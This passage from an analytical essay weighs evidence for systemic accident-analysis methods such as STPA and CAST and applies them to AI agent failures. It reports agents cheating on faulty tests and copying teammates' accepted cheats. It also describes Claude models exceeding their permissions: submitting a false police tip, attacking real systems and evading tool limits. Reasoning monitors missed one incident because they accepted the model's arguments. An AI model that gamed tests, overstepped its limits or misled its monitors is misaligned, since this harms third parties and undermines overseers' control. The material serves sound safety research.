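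A blind test is better evidence than a count of findings because the analysts could have missed the problem. But its value depends on how many other scenarios they listed. If their scenarios covered half of the problems the system could have, they would have had an even chance of including this one. Ten successes in ten such tests would be much more convincing, since the probability of that happening by luck would be about 1 in 1,000. The testers would also have to publish any cases in which STPA failed.

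The American nuclear regulator became interested in STPA because digital controls can go wrong in ways that its established methods handle poorly. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021), written by Thomas and three of the regulator's staff, describes six seminars, four workshops and a discussion forum, which 59 staff attended. The participants ranged from summer recruits to engineers with more than 20 years of experience. Using STPA, they found real flaws in the design and requirements of digital controls that teams using traditional methods had missed.

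That result is stronger evidence than a count of hazards, because the flaws were real. But it doesn't show how often older methods find flaws that systemic ones miss. If organisers choose systems with flaws that the older methods missed, those methods cannot do better. In a balanced test, new teams would use each method to analyse all of these systems and an equal number whose flaws were found with fault trees or FMEA. The teams' guides would not be told the answers, since an expert who knows where the flaw is can easily steer people toward it.

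The NRC's staff thought STPA would be a useful addition to their reviews, but they had no criteria for judging whether somebody else had done an STPA analysis well. They also knew the result depended on the team's skill. Thomas and colleagues report that a small team with varied backgrounds can achieve consistent results. The tests by Hulme and colleagues were less encouraging, although their participants had less help from experts. The NRC's sessions were also much shorter than the 80-hour course that Thomas and colleagues mention as extensive training.

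In 2023 the NRC did its own case study, on a digital system for shutting down a reactor, using materials based mainly on a design that its developer had withdrawn. One team applied STPA with the help of a facilitator, while another learned the basics of the method and watched. Neither team used an older method, so the study did not compare STPA with one. It was meant to prepare the NRC to review analyses that companies might submit.

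NEI, the American nuclear industry's trade association, proposed in 2021 that companies combine STPA with probabilistic safety assessment when designing digital safety systems. The proposal is evidence that the industry takes STPA seriously, but not that plants using it are safer. Combining the methods makes sense because STPA helps engineers find interactions they would otherwise leave out of their calculations, but doesn't supply the probabilities they need to decide which risks matter most.

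### Stronger fixes and fewer accidents

A method could reveal more causes and still lead to poor fixes. In hospitals, the usual simpler method is root cause analysis, in which a team reconstructs an incident and keeps asking why each thing happened. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, developed a scale for grading the recommendations these teams make. Training and new policies count as weak because they depend on people remembering what to do. Checklists and extra staff are intermediate, and physical changes that make a mistake difficult or impossible are strong.

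Researchers could rank the recommendations from systemic methods on the same scale. Most of the Moerdijk recommendations described earlier would probably rank as weak or intermediate, since they concern paperwork and staffing rather than physical changes. An ordinary root cause analysis of a wiring mistake might well lead to a connector that fits only the right socket, which would rank as strong. A simpler diagnosis may therefore lead to a stronger remedy than a systemic one.

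The scale measures how reliably a change will prevent a particular mistake, not how many kinds of accident the change could prevent. A contract that requires suppliers to report when they alter a catalyst might prevent several kinds of accident, whereas the connector prevents only wrong connections. Comparing methods on this scale alone would therefore be somewhat unfair to systemic methods, so researchers would also need to track what happened after each change.

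A group of hospitals could compare CAST with root cause analysis by randomly assigning each of its sites to one method. Investigators in both groups would have equal training and the same number of hours per incident. Reviewers who did not know which method had produced a recommendation would grade its strength. A year later, they would check whether the hospital had carried it out and whether similar incidents had happened again.

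A comparison should give each method the same number of hours, because time spent on one investigation is not available for another. If CAST takes twice as long as a simpler method, as STAMP did at Grayrigg, a hospital with enough hours to investigate ten incidents with CAST could investigate twenty with the simpler method. Even if each CAST investigation prevents more harm, the twenty simpler ones could prevent more in total.

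Showing a difference in accidents would take a much larger trial than showing a difference in recommendations. Suppose each hospital has an average of one serious incident every two years, and CAST reduces the number by a fifth. With 100 hospitals in each group, we would expect 50 incidents in a year with root cause analysis and 40 with CAST, a gap that could easily arise by chance. If incidents happen independently, researchers would need about 700 hospitals in each group for a year, or 100 in each for seven years, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Less serious incidents are more common, so a trial that counted them could be smaller, provided staff in both groups were equally willing to report them.

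## Can systemic explanations of AI failures be tested?

Several writers have applied normal accident theory to artificial intelligence, but few have made it easier to test. *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) argued that regulators should treat accidents in AI systems as inevitable, because many algorithms are too opaque to predict and many act too fast for anyone to stop an error from spreading. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) said that a normal accident involving AI was "only a matter of time". Neither paper gives a rate, so no number of years without such an accident would count against either claim.

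The two papers also disagree about where AI belongs on Perrow's chart. Maas considers many AI applications tightly coupled, arguably more so than nuclear reactors. Bianchi and colleagues put the AI of 2023 in the same quadrant as universities, complex but loosely coupled, because few systems passed one model's output to another. The chart has no units, so measurement can't settle the disagreement, and the two papers also use "coupling" differently. Maas uses it mainly for speed, and Bianchi and colleagues use it mainly for connections between models. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) uses "strong coupling" for agents that are too close and too similar. A single trading program that acts within milliseconds would be tightly coupled only in Maas's sense.

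Maas names some exceptions. A sentencing algorithm may be biased, but courts act on its output slowly enough for somebody to notice a mistake. If this is right, runaway errors should be rarer where people have time to review decisions, and that could be tested. Maas left this to future research on which sectors are more or less prone to such accidents. Counting near misses may not help, because Maas thinks it may be unclear what one looks like in some AI systems.

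Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, came closer to a measure by asking analysts to rate an AI system's coupling and complexity from 1 to 5 before anything has gone wrong. They admit that the line between linear and complex interactions is subjective and that fine grades of coupling are likely to be arbitrary. The ratings could still support a test if several people independently scored a set of systems before release and researchers later compared the scores with accident counts.

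Later papers mostly restate the theory. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes Perrow's catastrophes as "a structural inevitability". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more careful and says that anyone who applies Perrow to a particular AI deployment must explain which interactions matter. That is a better starting point because researchers can test a claim about a specific interaction.

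### Rerunning and rewiring

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans steps and uses tools, for example to edit files or send messages. Researchers can copy a group of agents exactly, whereas Wolf could compare refineries but not duplicate one. They can run the group hundreds of times, then change one connection and run it hundreds of times more.

Researchers can test the claim that a failure comes from how agents interact by changing the connections between the agents while keeping the agents the same. If the claim is true, at least one such change should alter the failure rate. If removing the connection that an analyst blamed never changes the rate, the analyst was wrong. When a failure occurs in 10 per cent of runs with a connection and 2 per cent without it, about 140 runs of each kind would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

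*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) includes an unusually well-controlled test of this sort. Each agent in a group of nine saw a shared record and a number, then chose between two options. The nine numbers were identical in one condition and all different in the other. Across all groups, the two conditions used the same prompts, so only the grouping differed. With a model called Sol, groups averaged 7.25 completions when the numbers differed and 5.12 when they were the same. With Gemini, the averages were 7.25 and 5.50. Nobody could have predicted these gaps by studying the agents one at a time. With Haiku, every agent chose the same option in both conditions, so the grouping made no difference.

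A positive result refutes the idea that testing each agent alone is enough. It does not refute event-chain models, since a chain of events can run through several agents. Nor does it establish that the failure was an emergent AI failure, in which interacting AI components, users or institutions produce a harmful outcome although no single component is faulty by its own specification. Establishing that also requires checking the agents' conduct against their instructions.

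### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. Every agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents were told not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. Those that made the faulty test pass anyway were cheating, which is known as reward hacking.

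Agents running on gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, cheated 7 per cent of the time when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of each member's submissions, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68. Someone who had compared only teams and lone agents would have mistaken the sentence's effect for an effect of teamwork.

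Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent went on to cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The teams produced the cheats themselves, and Vaid did not assign which agents would see one, so the agents that did may have been working on problems that were easier to cheat on.

Other experiments avoid this weakness because Vaid planted the record and decided what each agent would see. One of them varied the number of accepted cheats in the record. The table shows the percentage of agents that cheated.

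| Accepted cheats in the record | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| **One** | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| **Three** | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Equal percentages in every row would have refuted the claim that exposure spreads cheating. The claim did fail for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. So whether cheating spreads depends on the agents as well as on what passes between them. The agents that cheated also broke an explicit rule, so this is not a pure case of emergent AI failure.

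Vaid's explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission. In support of this, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when only the label on a cheat was changed, by adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But 68 per cent is still high, and another result suggests that agents were partly just picking up a method. Showing lone agents a working cheat with no author raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, and attributing it to an accepted teammate made no further difference. The source did have some effect in a different experiment, where all 84 agents copied a cheat presented as a teammate's and 72 of 84 copied the same code presented as their own earlier attempt.

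Vaid also compared clustered networks, in which an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of one another, with networks whose links had been reshuffled. Each of the 12 networks had 256 positions, including one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents, and every agent saw the code of six neighbours. On the first of two problems, cheating reached 34 per cent in the reshuffled networks and 26 per cent in the clustered ones. Nobody cheated on the second problem, which left only eight networks for the comparison, judging by the number of agents. This is the study's most direct test of connections, but Vaid says it had little power to detect a difference.

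In the network, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. The neighbours' cheating may not explain the whole difference, because Vaid assigned the first cheater but not the later ones, and agents close to one another also shared other influences. For example, in a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail was enough to raise cheating from 0 to 14 per cent.

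Some of the remedies Vaid tried worked poorly. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing the reviewed code, even though it was nearly always labelled as rejected. A warning in the team's chat worked much better if it came early. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied one the system had already accepted. With one cheater among six teammates and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In the networks, cheating was at 12 per cent after three rounds with warnings and 30 per cent without them. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it has passed hidden tests, and suggests that researchers test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

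### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied a failure in which the agents mostly did the work they had been given. They compared a single agent with a team of nine running on the same model. In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight programmers, who had no direct contact with one another. The researchers tested both arrangements with five Claude models, usually running each about 30 times per model.

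One task was to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the test group had sepsis, and treating 27 of them at $4,000 each while discharging everyone else at $500 would cost an average of $1,445. The researchers measured which goal the agents sacrificed. The other task was to recommend news articles when the most popular ones were mostly misinformation.

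Teams made less safe choices than single agents, but the size of the gap varied by model and task. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents, while with Sonnet 4.6 it was about 1 point lower. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. Equal scores for teams and single agents would have refuted the claim that the team arrangement reduced safety. Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the arrangements at random, so the arrangement caused the gap, although a team differs from a single agent in several ways at once, including how the work is divided and what each agent can see.

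The researchers attribute the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. If this is right, agents in teams should be less likely to test the finished program, notice that it harms patients and try to fix it. Teams and single agents that behaved alike in these three respects should then have similar safety scores. This was nearly true on the sepsis task, where adjusting for the three behaviours shrank the average gap across the five models from 24 points to 4. On the news task, the gap shrank only from 12.4 points to 10.4, a change that was not statistically significant.

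The researchers did not assign those behaviours, and they say that this part of the analysis is not causal. The measurements may also be biased, because the language model that labelled the agents' behaviour from the records of each run already knew the run's final result. Fischhoff found that people who know an outcome misjudge which facts mattered, and a model might do the same. The model was instructed to support every label with a quotation, which offers some protection.

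Giving one agent responsibility for the whole system is a stronger test because the researchers could assign that responsibility. The table shows how many points each arrangement added to the basic team's safety score, averaged over the five models.

| | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| **Single agent instead of a team** | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| **Team with a safety lead** | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| **Team with a written safety specification** | 15.2 | 5.3 |
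| **Team with both** | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| **Team with a group chat** | 12.5 | 4.3 |

Appointing a safety lead closed the gap on the sepsis task but did almost nothing on the news task, as one would expect if diffusion of responsibility were not the main problem there. The written specification helped on both tasks without making agents noticeably more likely to test or repair the program. Srinivasan and colleagues think it simply made them more cautious.

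Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider safety. The group chat is the remedy closest to a change of connections, because it let the programmers communicate. On the sepsis task, it added 54 points with Mythos Preview but subtracted about 3 with Opus 4.6, so the effect of the same change can depend heavily on the model. In another set of tasks, which involved writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised the ethics scores of Opus 4.1 teams above those of a single agent.

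### Agents that share a budget or a calendar

In the first two studies, each team worked for a single client. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave each agent a different user. In its 77 scenarios, the users competed over a shared computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for releasing software. The researchers compared three arrangements: one coordinator serving all the users, a team with one agent per user, and the same kind of team without a message channel. They usually ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario.

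Coordinators did better than communicating teams in all four settings. With Claude Opus 5, coordinators achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result when sharing out the computing budget, and teams achieved 30 per cent. In the software queue, the figures were 92 and 81 per cent. Equal results would have counted against the claim that separate agents made the group worse off. The researchers chose the arrangement for each run, so this is an experimental comparison. However, a coordinator has every user's request from the start, so the teams may have done worse because they lacked information as much as because of how their members interacted.

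Removing only the message channel is closer to cutting a link. When agents shared the computing budget, this reduced the Opus 5 teams from 30 to 7 per cent of the best result. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without the channel, succeeding with 81 per cent of urgent patients, against 69.5 per cent for teams that could send messages. The clinic's agents could still read shared patient notes, however. An analyst who recommended better communication in both settings would have been wrong about the clinic.

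Some of the other findings are only associations. In budget teams running Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent as the teams grew from four agents to sixteen. Diffusion of responsibility may explain the drop, but the larger teams also had different scenarios. In the group orders, one user made a special request, such as having only a side dish. The request was almost always sent, but the agent that placed the order had often not received it in time. Orders met the request in 56 to 68 per cent of cases when it had arrived in time and in 19 to 36 per cent when it had not.

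Paliskara and colleagues then tested whether late messages had caused the failures. They repeated failed team runs under different rules. The table shows how often the order met the request the second time.

| Change before the rerun | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| **Only a lead agent may place the order** | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| **Nobody may order with messages unread** | 73.1% | 62.3% |
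| **The same, plus notes on each item and confirmation by its owner** | 78.9% | 72.0% |

The explanation would have failed if blocking orders with unread messages had worked no better than an unchanged rerun, but it worked considerably better. The unchanged rerun in the first row matters just as much, because 47 per cent of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded with no change. Without that control, the researchers might have credited the lead agent with those successes.

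A lead did help in other settings. Budget teams with a lead that ranked jobs by value beat the coordinator when there were four or eight users. In the clinic, it was enough to instruct agents not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, to act on what they heard from other callers, and to book before ending the call. With these instructions, the success rate of the Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the original coordinator's 84.3. The agents' priorities seem to have been a large part of the problem, although it first appeared as a difference between arrangements.

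These teams come closer to emergent AI failure than Vaid's cheaters, because an agent can serve its own user reasonably and still leave the group worse off. But in more than half of the team runs for group orders with each Claude model, another model that judged the transcripts flagged at least one agent for making a claim about a person that its information did not support.

### The limits of rerunning

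Rerunning a failed run often does not reproduce the failure. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failed runs by groups of agents and repeated each one three times, with the model set to pick its most likely output every time. On average, a rerun produced the same failure 68 per cent of the time, and 41 per cent of cases failed the same way in all three reruns. If every failure had been equally repeatable, that second figure would have been about 31 per cent, so some failures are evidently stable while others depend heavily on chance.

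*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains why even that setting does not remove the variation. Companies that host models process many requests together, and small differences in rounding can change the output. A model running by itself on a local machine with a fixed random seed repeated its output exactly.

Recording the original run makes a failure easier to reproduce. Luan and colleagues saved the task, the starting conditions, the settings, the order of events and every response from a model or tool. They then fed the saved responses back to the agents up to a chosen point and let the agents continue live. This raised the rate of reproducing the same failure from 68 to 81 per cent. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, replayed six failures entirely from the record 20 times, with identical results. But a full replay only repeats what happened. To find out what would have happened with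 a different connection, an investigator has to run the agents live from the point of the change, many times.

A company that has kept only the final output can't do any of this. It could build a similar group of agents and measure how often it fails. That might show that a certain arrangement is dangerous in general, but not that it caused the accident. An outside investigator may also find that the supplier has withdrawn the model. Using a newer one changes the agents as well as the connections, and the differences between models in all three studies suggest that the answer could change too. Vaid mentions an earlier study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's own tests.

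Reruns are also a poor way to study very rare failures. Suppose that removing a connection halves the risk of a disaster from one in 10,000 runs to one in 20,000. Researchers would need about 470,000 runs with the connection and another 470,000 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. One pass through 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together* with an Opus 5 team uses about 3.4 billion tokens, the units of text that a model processes. At that rate, each set of 470,000 runs would use about 22 trillion tokens. Copying agents therefore does not remove the difficulty that researchers faced with refineries for the accidents that concern Perrow most.

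The laboratory settings are also narrow. Vaid put a faulty test into every problem, Srinivasan and colleagues set goals that no program could meet, and Paliskara and colleagues used language models to help write the users' requests. None of the three studies included managers under pressure to release a product, a regulator, or customers who learn to work around a system's faults. These factors belong to the upper levels of an AcciMap. Researchers cannot rerun a company's history with a different budget to see whether its agents still fail, so claims about those levels need comparisons between real organisations. For example, a study could track many companies that use similar agents but divide responsibility for them differently.

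## How can an AI investigation lead to a fix that works?

When AI agents fail, their developer needs to know what to change. Rerunning the agents can show whether a suspected cause matters, but someone first has to find a possible cause, and the record of a single run may be more than a hundred steps long. Researchers have therefore tried using language models to read these records and identify the agent and step responsible.

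### Naming the agent and the step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from 127 groups of agents trying to answer factual questions, often by searching the web. An algorithm designed all but one of the groups. Three experts read the records and decided which agent was most to blame for each failure, and at which step. This took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their answers and disagreed about some of these. They then discussed them until they reached a consensus, so the final labels look more certain than they are.

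The researchers then gave the same job to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It read each record all at once, read it one step at a time, or repeatedly narrowed it to the half that seemed to contain the mistake. The table averages its accuracy over the two kinds of group, with and without access to the correct answer to the original question.

| | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| **Random guess** | 20.6% | 11.6% |
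| **Whole record at once** | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| **One step at a time** | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| **Repeated halving** | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The model's best method found the right agent about half the time, but no method found the right step much more often than guessing would. On the longest records (93 to 130 steps), accuracy for steps fell almost to zero. Two models built for longer reasoning, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, were not consistently better. All these models are now old, and current models may do much better. Researchers have also kept working on the problem, and *DCFA* (2026) proposes a method inspired by causal reasoning.

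Totals were more useful than individual verdicts. In the group that people had designed, all three methods and the experts attributed the most failures to the web-browsing agent. A developer with dozens of failures could reasonably start with that agent, even though many of the individual verdicts would be wrong.

Higher accuracy would not settle whether a failure of interaction has one decisive step. Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. This is a but-for cause, and a failure can have several. They choose the earliest, which is a stopping rule, and an investigator might have good reasons to choose a later one. Their definition also assumes that once the mistake is corrected, the agents' later actions are correct. Taken literally, this makes a harmless early slip decisive, because correcting it removes the later mistakes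 too. The experts didn't rerun the agents with the mistake corrected, so they had to imagine from the records what would have happened.

Suppose one agent reports a price in euros without naming the currency, and the next agent reads it as dollars. Neither has broken its instructions, and a change to either would have prevented the failure. An investigator who follows the rule of choosing the earliest mistake would blame the first agent. But if a developer replaces that agent with a better one, the new agent might also leave out the currency. Adding a currency field to the message would be simpler, but someone looking for a faulty agent could easily miss this fix.

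*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows one failure to have several labels, because its causes may interact. That suits the currency example better. But a longer list of labels doesn't help the developer find out which of the labelled causes is worth removing.

### Sorting failures into types

Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied what kinds of failure occur instead of which agent was responsible. The first version of their dataset covered 150 tasks and five frameworks, which are software kits for building groups of agents. It later grew to more than 1,600 annotated records from seven frameworks. They identified 14 types of failure in three categories. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in a version with just over 200 records, 42 per cent of failures came from how people had specified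 the system, 37 per cent from agents working at cross purposes, and 21 per cent from poor checking of the result.

Cemri and colleagues reported that their annotators agreed closely (0.88 after correcting for chance), more than the HFACS coders in Ergai's study did. But the annotators had developed the definitions by comparing their answers, so people who only had the written list might agree less.

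The categories suggest where to look, but their shares don't show how many failures each kind of fix would prevent. An effective final check could catch mistakes from all three categories, so better checking might prevent far more than 21 per cent of the failures. But it might prevent very few if the checking agent shared the other agents' misunderstanding.

Cemri and colleagues tried rewriting the agents' roles and changing how the agents worked together. In the first version of the study, this improved the results of ChatDev, a group of agents that writes software, by 14 per cent. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review that covers the study, reports that such measures were not enough on their own. Cemri and colleagues also concluded that better models would not be enough, because even a group of capable members can fail if it is badly organised. This is plausible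 for the failures in their records, but it isn't a general rule. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, although other models in the same arrangement usually did.

A list of failure types also reflects the systems its makers studied. The agents in most of these frameworks share a workspace, while agents from different companies keep their information private. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that some failures among private agents have no equivalent in the earlier list, such as never discovering that another agent has an ability they need. Other types on that list, such as losing the shared conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own. An investigator who used the wrong list would look for problems that couldn't occur and could miss some that did.

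### STPA and CAST for AI

Analysts can also apply Leveson's methods to AI before anything fails. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws seven lessons from Leveson's field for people who design and govern AI systems. The main one is that they can't make a system safe by improving the model alone, and must also analyse the users and institutions around it.

In *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm*, Rismani and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 people who worked on machine learning in industry and asked for their first reactions to STPA and FMEA. They concluded that both methods could give developers a suitable structure for assessing social and ethical risks, but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry. They called on other researchers to test whether the methods worked. First reactions can show whether people would be willing to try a method, but not whether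 it prevents harm.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied STPA to a published argument for the safety of an AI agent working inside a company. Mylius listed control actions that could be unsafe, worked out how some of them might come about, and found causes that a less structured analysis could miss. He advised companies developing the most capable models to use STPA alongside their existing tests and capability limits. This was an exercise on paper, so it couldn't show whether following the advice would reduce incidents.

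Real incidents are a better test of whether a systemic analysis adds anything. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes actions that Claude models took on real websites during tests and internal use. The models ran commands on outside servers, submitted sensitive forms, reached restricted data and got around limits in their own tools. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact.

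Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed most of the cases to Claude's tendency, when it couldn't finish a task, to work around a restriction instead of stopping.

The best-documented case fits that explanation less well. A model had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July, it sent made-up information to a police department through an online form. Its instructions prohibited several kinds of action, including logging in and buying things, but not submitting forms. Anthropic didn't find out about the submission until 28 September.

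An event-chain account could stop at the false message. A CAST analyst would also ask why the instructions didn't cover forms, why the test ran on live websites, and why nobody noticed for ten weeks. The case partly resembles the English chemical reactor, where the computer did what the programmers had been told to make it do. But most people given those instructions would have known not to send invented evidence to the police, so the model's judgement was part of the problem.

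Anthropic's changes address several of these causes. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company turned off live internet access for its internal tests. Bot Mutiny adds that access will stay off until Anthropic confirms that its monitoring works, and that the company is moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment.

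Anthropic also built tools to block such actions, and they blocked every case in the report in the company's tests. This is reassuring, but the company already knew what those cases looked like. A harder test would use new cases written by people who hadn't seen the tools, and would also count how often the tools blocked harmless actions. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight organisation, called for independent verification, which would be a good way to run such a test.

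Turning off the internet, by contrast, works even if nobody knows why a model misbehaves. It removes the hazard from the internal tests, but not from other work in which agents need the web.

### Changing the evidence and running the model again

In September, Anthropic had published a more revealing investigation of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' prompts included a statement that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The company's first explanation, in July, was that the models had attacked real targets because they thought they were in a simulation. Their written reasoning repeatedly included statements to that effect.

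If that explanation was right, showing the model that the targets were real should have stopped it. Anthropic's researchers edited the evidence at chosen points in the record of the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, and let the model continue from there. When they strengthened the evidence just before the model committed to its plan, it said the target might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent. It still went ahead in about 45 per cent of runs, roughly as often as before. Anthropic withdrew its explanation and concluded that the model had read the evidence in a biased way and been reckless.

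The July explanation was partly right. When the researchers added a line stating clearly that the target was a live machine on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, although in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had correctly identified its target as real but assumed it had permission to attack. Clues that it had no permission made it much less likely to continue. The same misconfiguration had therefore combined with different weaknesses in the two models, so a fix for one might not have worked for the other.

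The researchers also tested an obvious remedy, reminding Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch. The table shows how often it stopped, by the number of turns it had taken since the reminder.

| Turns since the reminder | Share of runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| **None** | 90% |
| **One** | 55% |
| **Two** | 45% |
| **Three** | 40% |
| **No reminder given** | 0% |

A developer who had tested only the condition in the first row would have thought the reminder was an excellent fix. But the runs in these incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours, so an instruction at the start would probably have had little effect by the end. The experiments also have limits, because another model simulated some of the outside world's responses, and the edited records still contained the tested model's earlier misbehaviour, which may have encouraged more of it.

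Anthropic found no single root cause in the training of Mythos 5, but it found several things to change. The next table shows how good the evidence is for four of them.

| Change | Evidence |
|---|---|
| **Isolate tests from the internet** | Anthropic believes that this would have prevented all the incidents |
| **Block dangerous actions as they happen** | New monitors reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents |
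| **Review the model's reasoning afterwards** | New monitors caught the other incidents but missed the one with Mythos 5 |
| **Use newer models** | In a simulated version, two newer models did serious harm about 30% of the time, against 80% for Mythos 5 |

The monitors that reviewed the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted its arguments that everything was simulated. The company could have improved the model's reasoning and the monitors separately without discovering this, because the problem was that the monitors depended on that reasoning. This systemic finding has a fairly specific remedy, which is to give the monitors evidence that the model hasn't interpreted for them, such as a record of the network traffic.

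The new models did better than Mythos 5, but 30 per cent is far too high to rely on the model alone. Isolation is the strongest of the four changes because it doesn't depend on what the model believes, but it needs checking. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a search of recent internal tests that found several misconfigurations that models had used without compromising any outside system. Finding these near misses gave the company a chance to repair the isolation before it failed more seriously.

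### Wrong refunds: an invented example

Most developers will have a less dramatic problem and a smaller budget. Suppose a shop uses three agents to handle refunds. The first reads the customer's complaint, the second looks up the order and works out the amount, and the third pays. In a test of 200 cases, they issue 30 wrong refunds. Somebody reads the 30 records and blames the second agent for most of the errors because its amounts are too high.

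One explanation is that the second agent is not capable enough. Another is that information is lost at the handover between the second agent and the third. For instance, the third agent can see that a customer has already received a partial refund, while the second can't, and neither mentions it. The records fit both explanations, but the two predict different results if the developer makes one change at a time and reruns the same 200 cases.

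| | Stronger model for the second agent | Confirmation at the handover |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction if the agent is too weak** | Far fewer than 30 | About 30 |
| **Prediction if information is lost** | About 30 | Far fewer than 30 |
| **Wrong refunds observed** | 27 | 6 |

With confirmation, the third agent has to state the amount and any earlier refunds, and the second agent has to agree before the payment goes out. The result favours the handover explanation. If the stronger model had left 5 wrong refunds and confirmation had left 28, the developer would have had to reject that explanation. Two results near 30 would have counted against both explanations. If both changes had worked, either a better agent or a better handover might have been enough, and the developer could have chosen the cheaper one.

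The drop from 30 to 27 could easily be chance. With 200 cases in each test, it is compatible with anything from a rise of about 5 percentage points to a fall of about 8, so a stronger model might still help somewhat. The developer didn't replace the first agent, so the test provides no evidence about it. The drop from 30 to 6 is much too large to be chance.

Wrong refunds could also have fallen because confirmation makes the agents look at each case twice, and a second look might catch mistakes whatever the agents tell each other. The developer can test this by having the second agent recheck its own work without hearing from the third. If that also leaves about 6 wrong refunds, lost information was not the main problem. Confirmation might also reduce wrong refunds by holding up payments in general, so the developer should count how many customers who were owed money didn't get it.

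After these tests, the developer should also try the fix on new cases. Whoever wrote the confirmation step had read the 30 failures and may have designed it around them. If most of those failures involved earlier refunds, a step that asks about earlier refunds will do well on them but may do nothing about discount codes or orders in another currency. The developer should run the new cases without the fix too, because they might be easier than the old ones. Suppose 200 new cases produce 31 wrong refunds without confirmation. If they produce 25 with it, the fix was mostly specific to the old cases. If they produce 7, it probably works more widely.

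Testing on new cases also guards against choosing a fix that only looked good by chance. If a developer tried 20 useless changes on the original cases, at least one would more likely than not appear to cut the wrong refunds to 21 or fewer. The developer would probably pick that one, and its apparent advantage would disappear when it was tested on new cases.

Six wrong refunds in 200 also gives only a rough estimate of the true rate, which could plausibly be from 1.4 to 6.4 per cent. That is a big difference for a shop that pays thousands of refunds a month.

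### When nobody can rerun the failure

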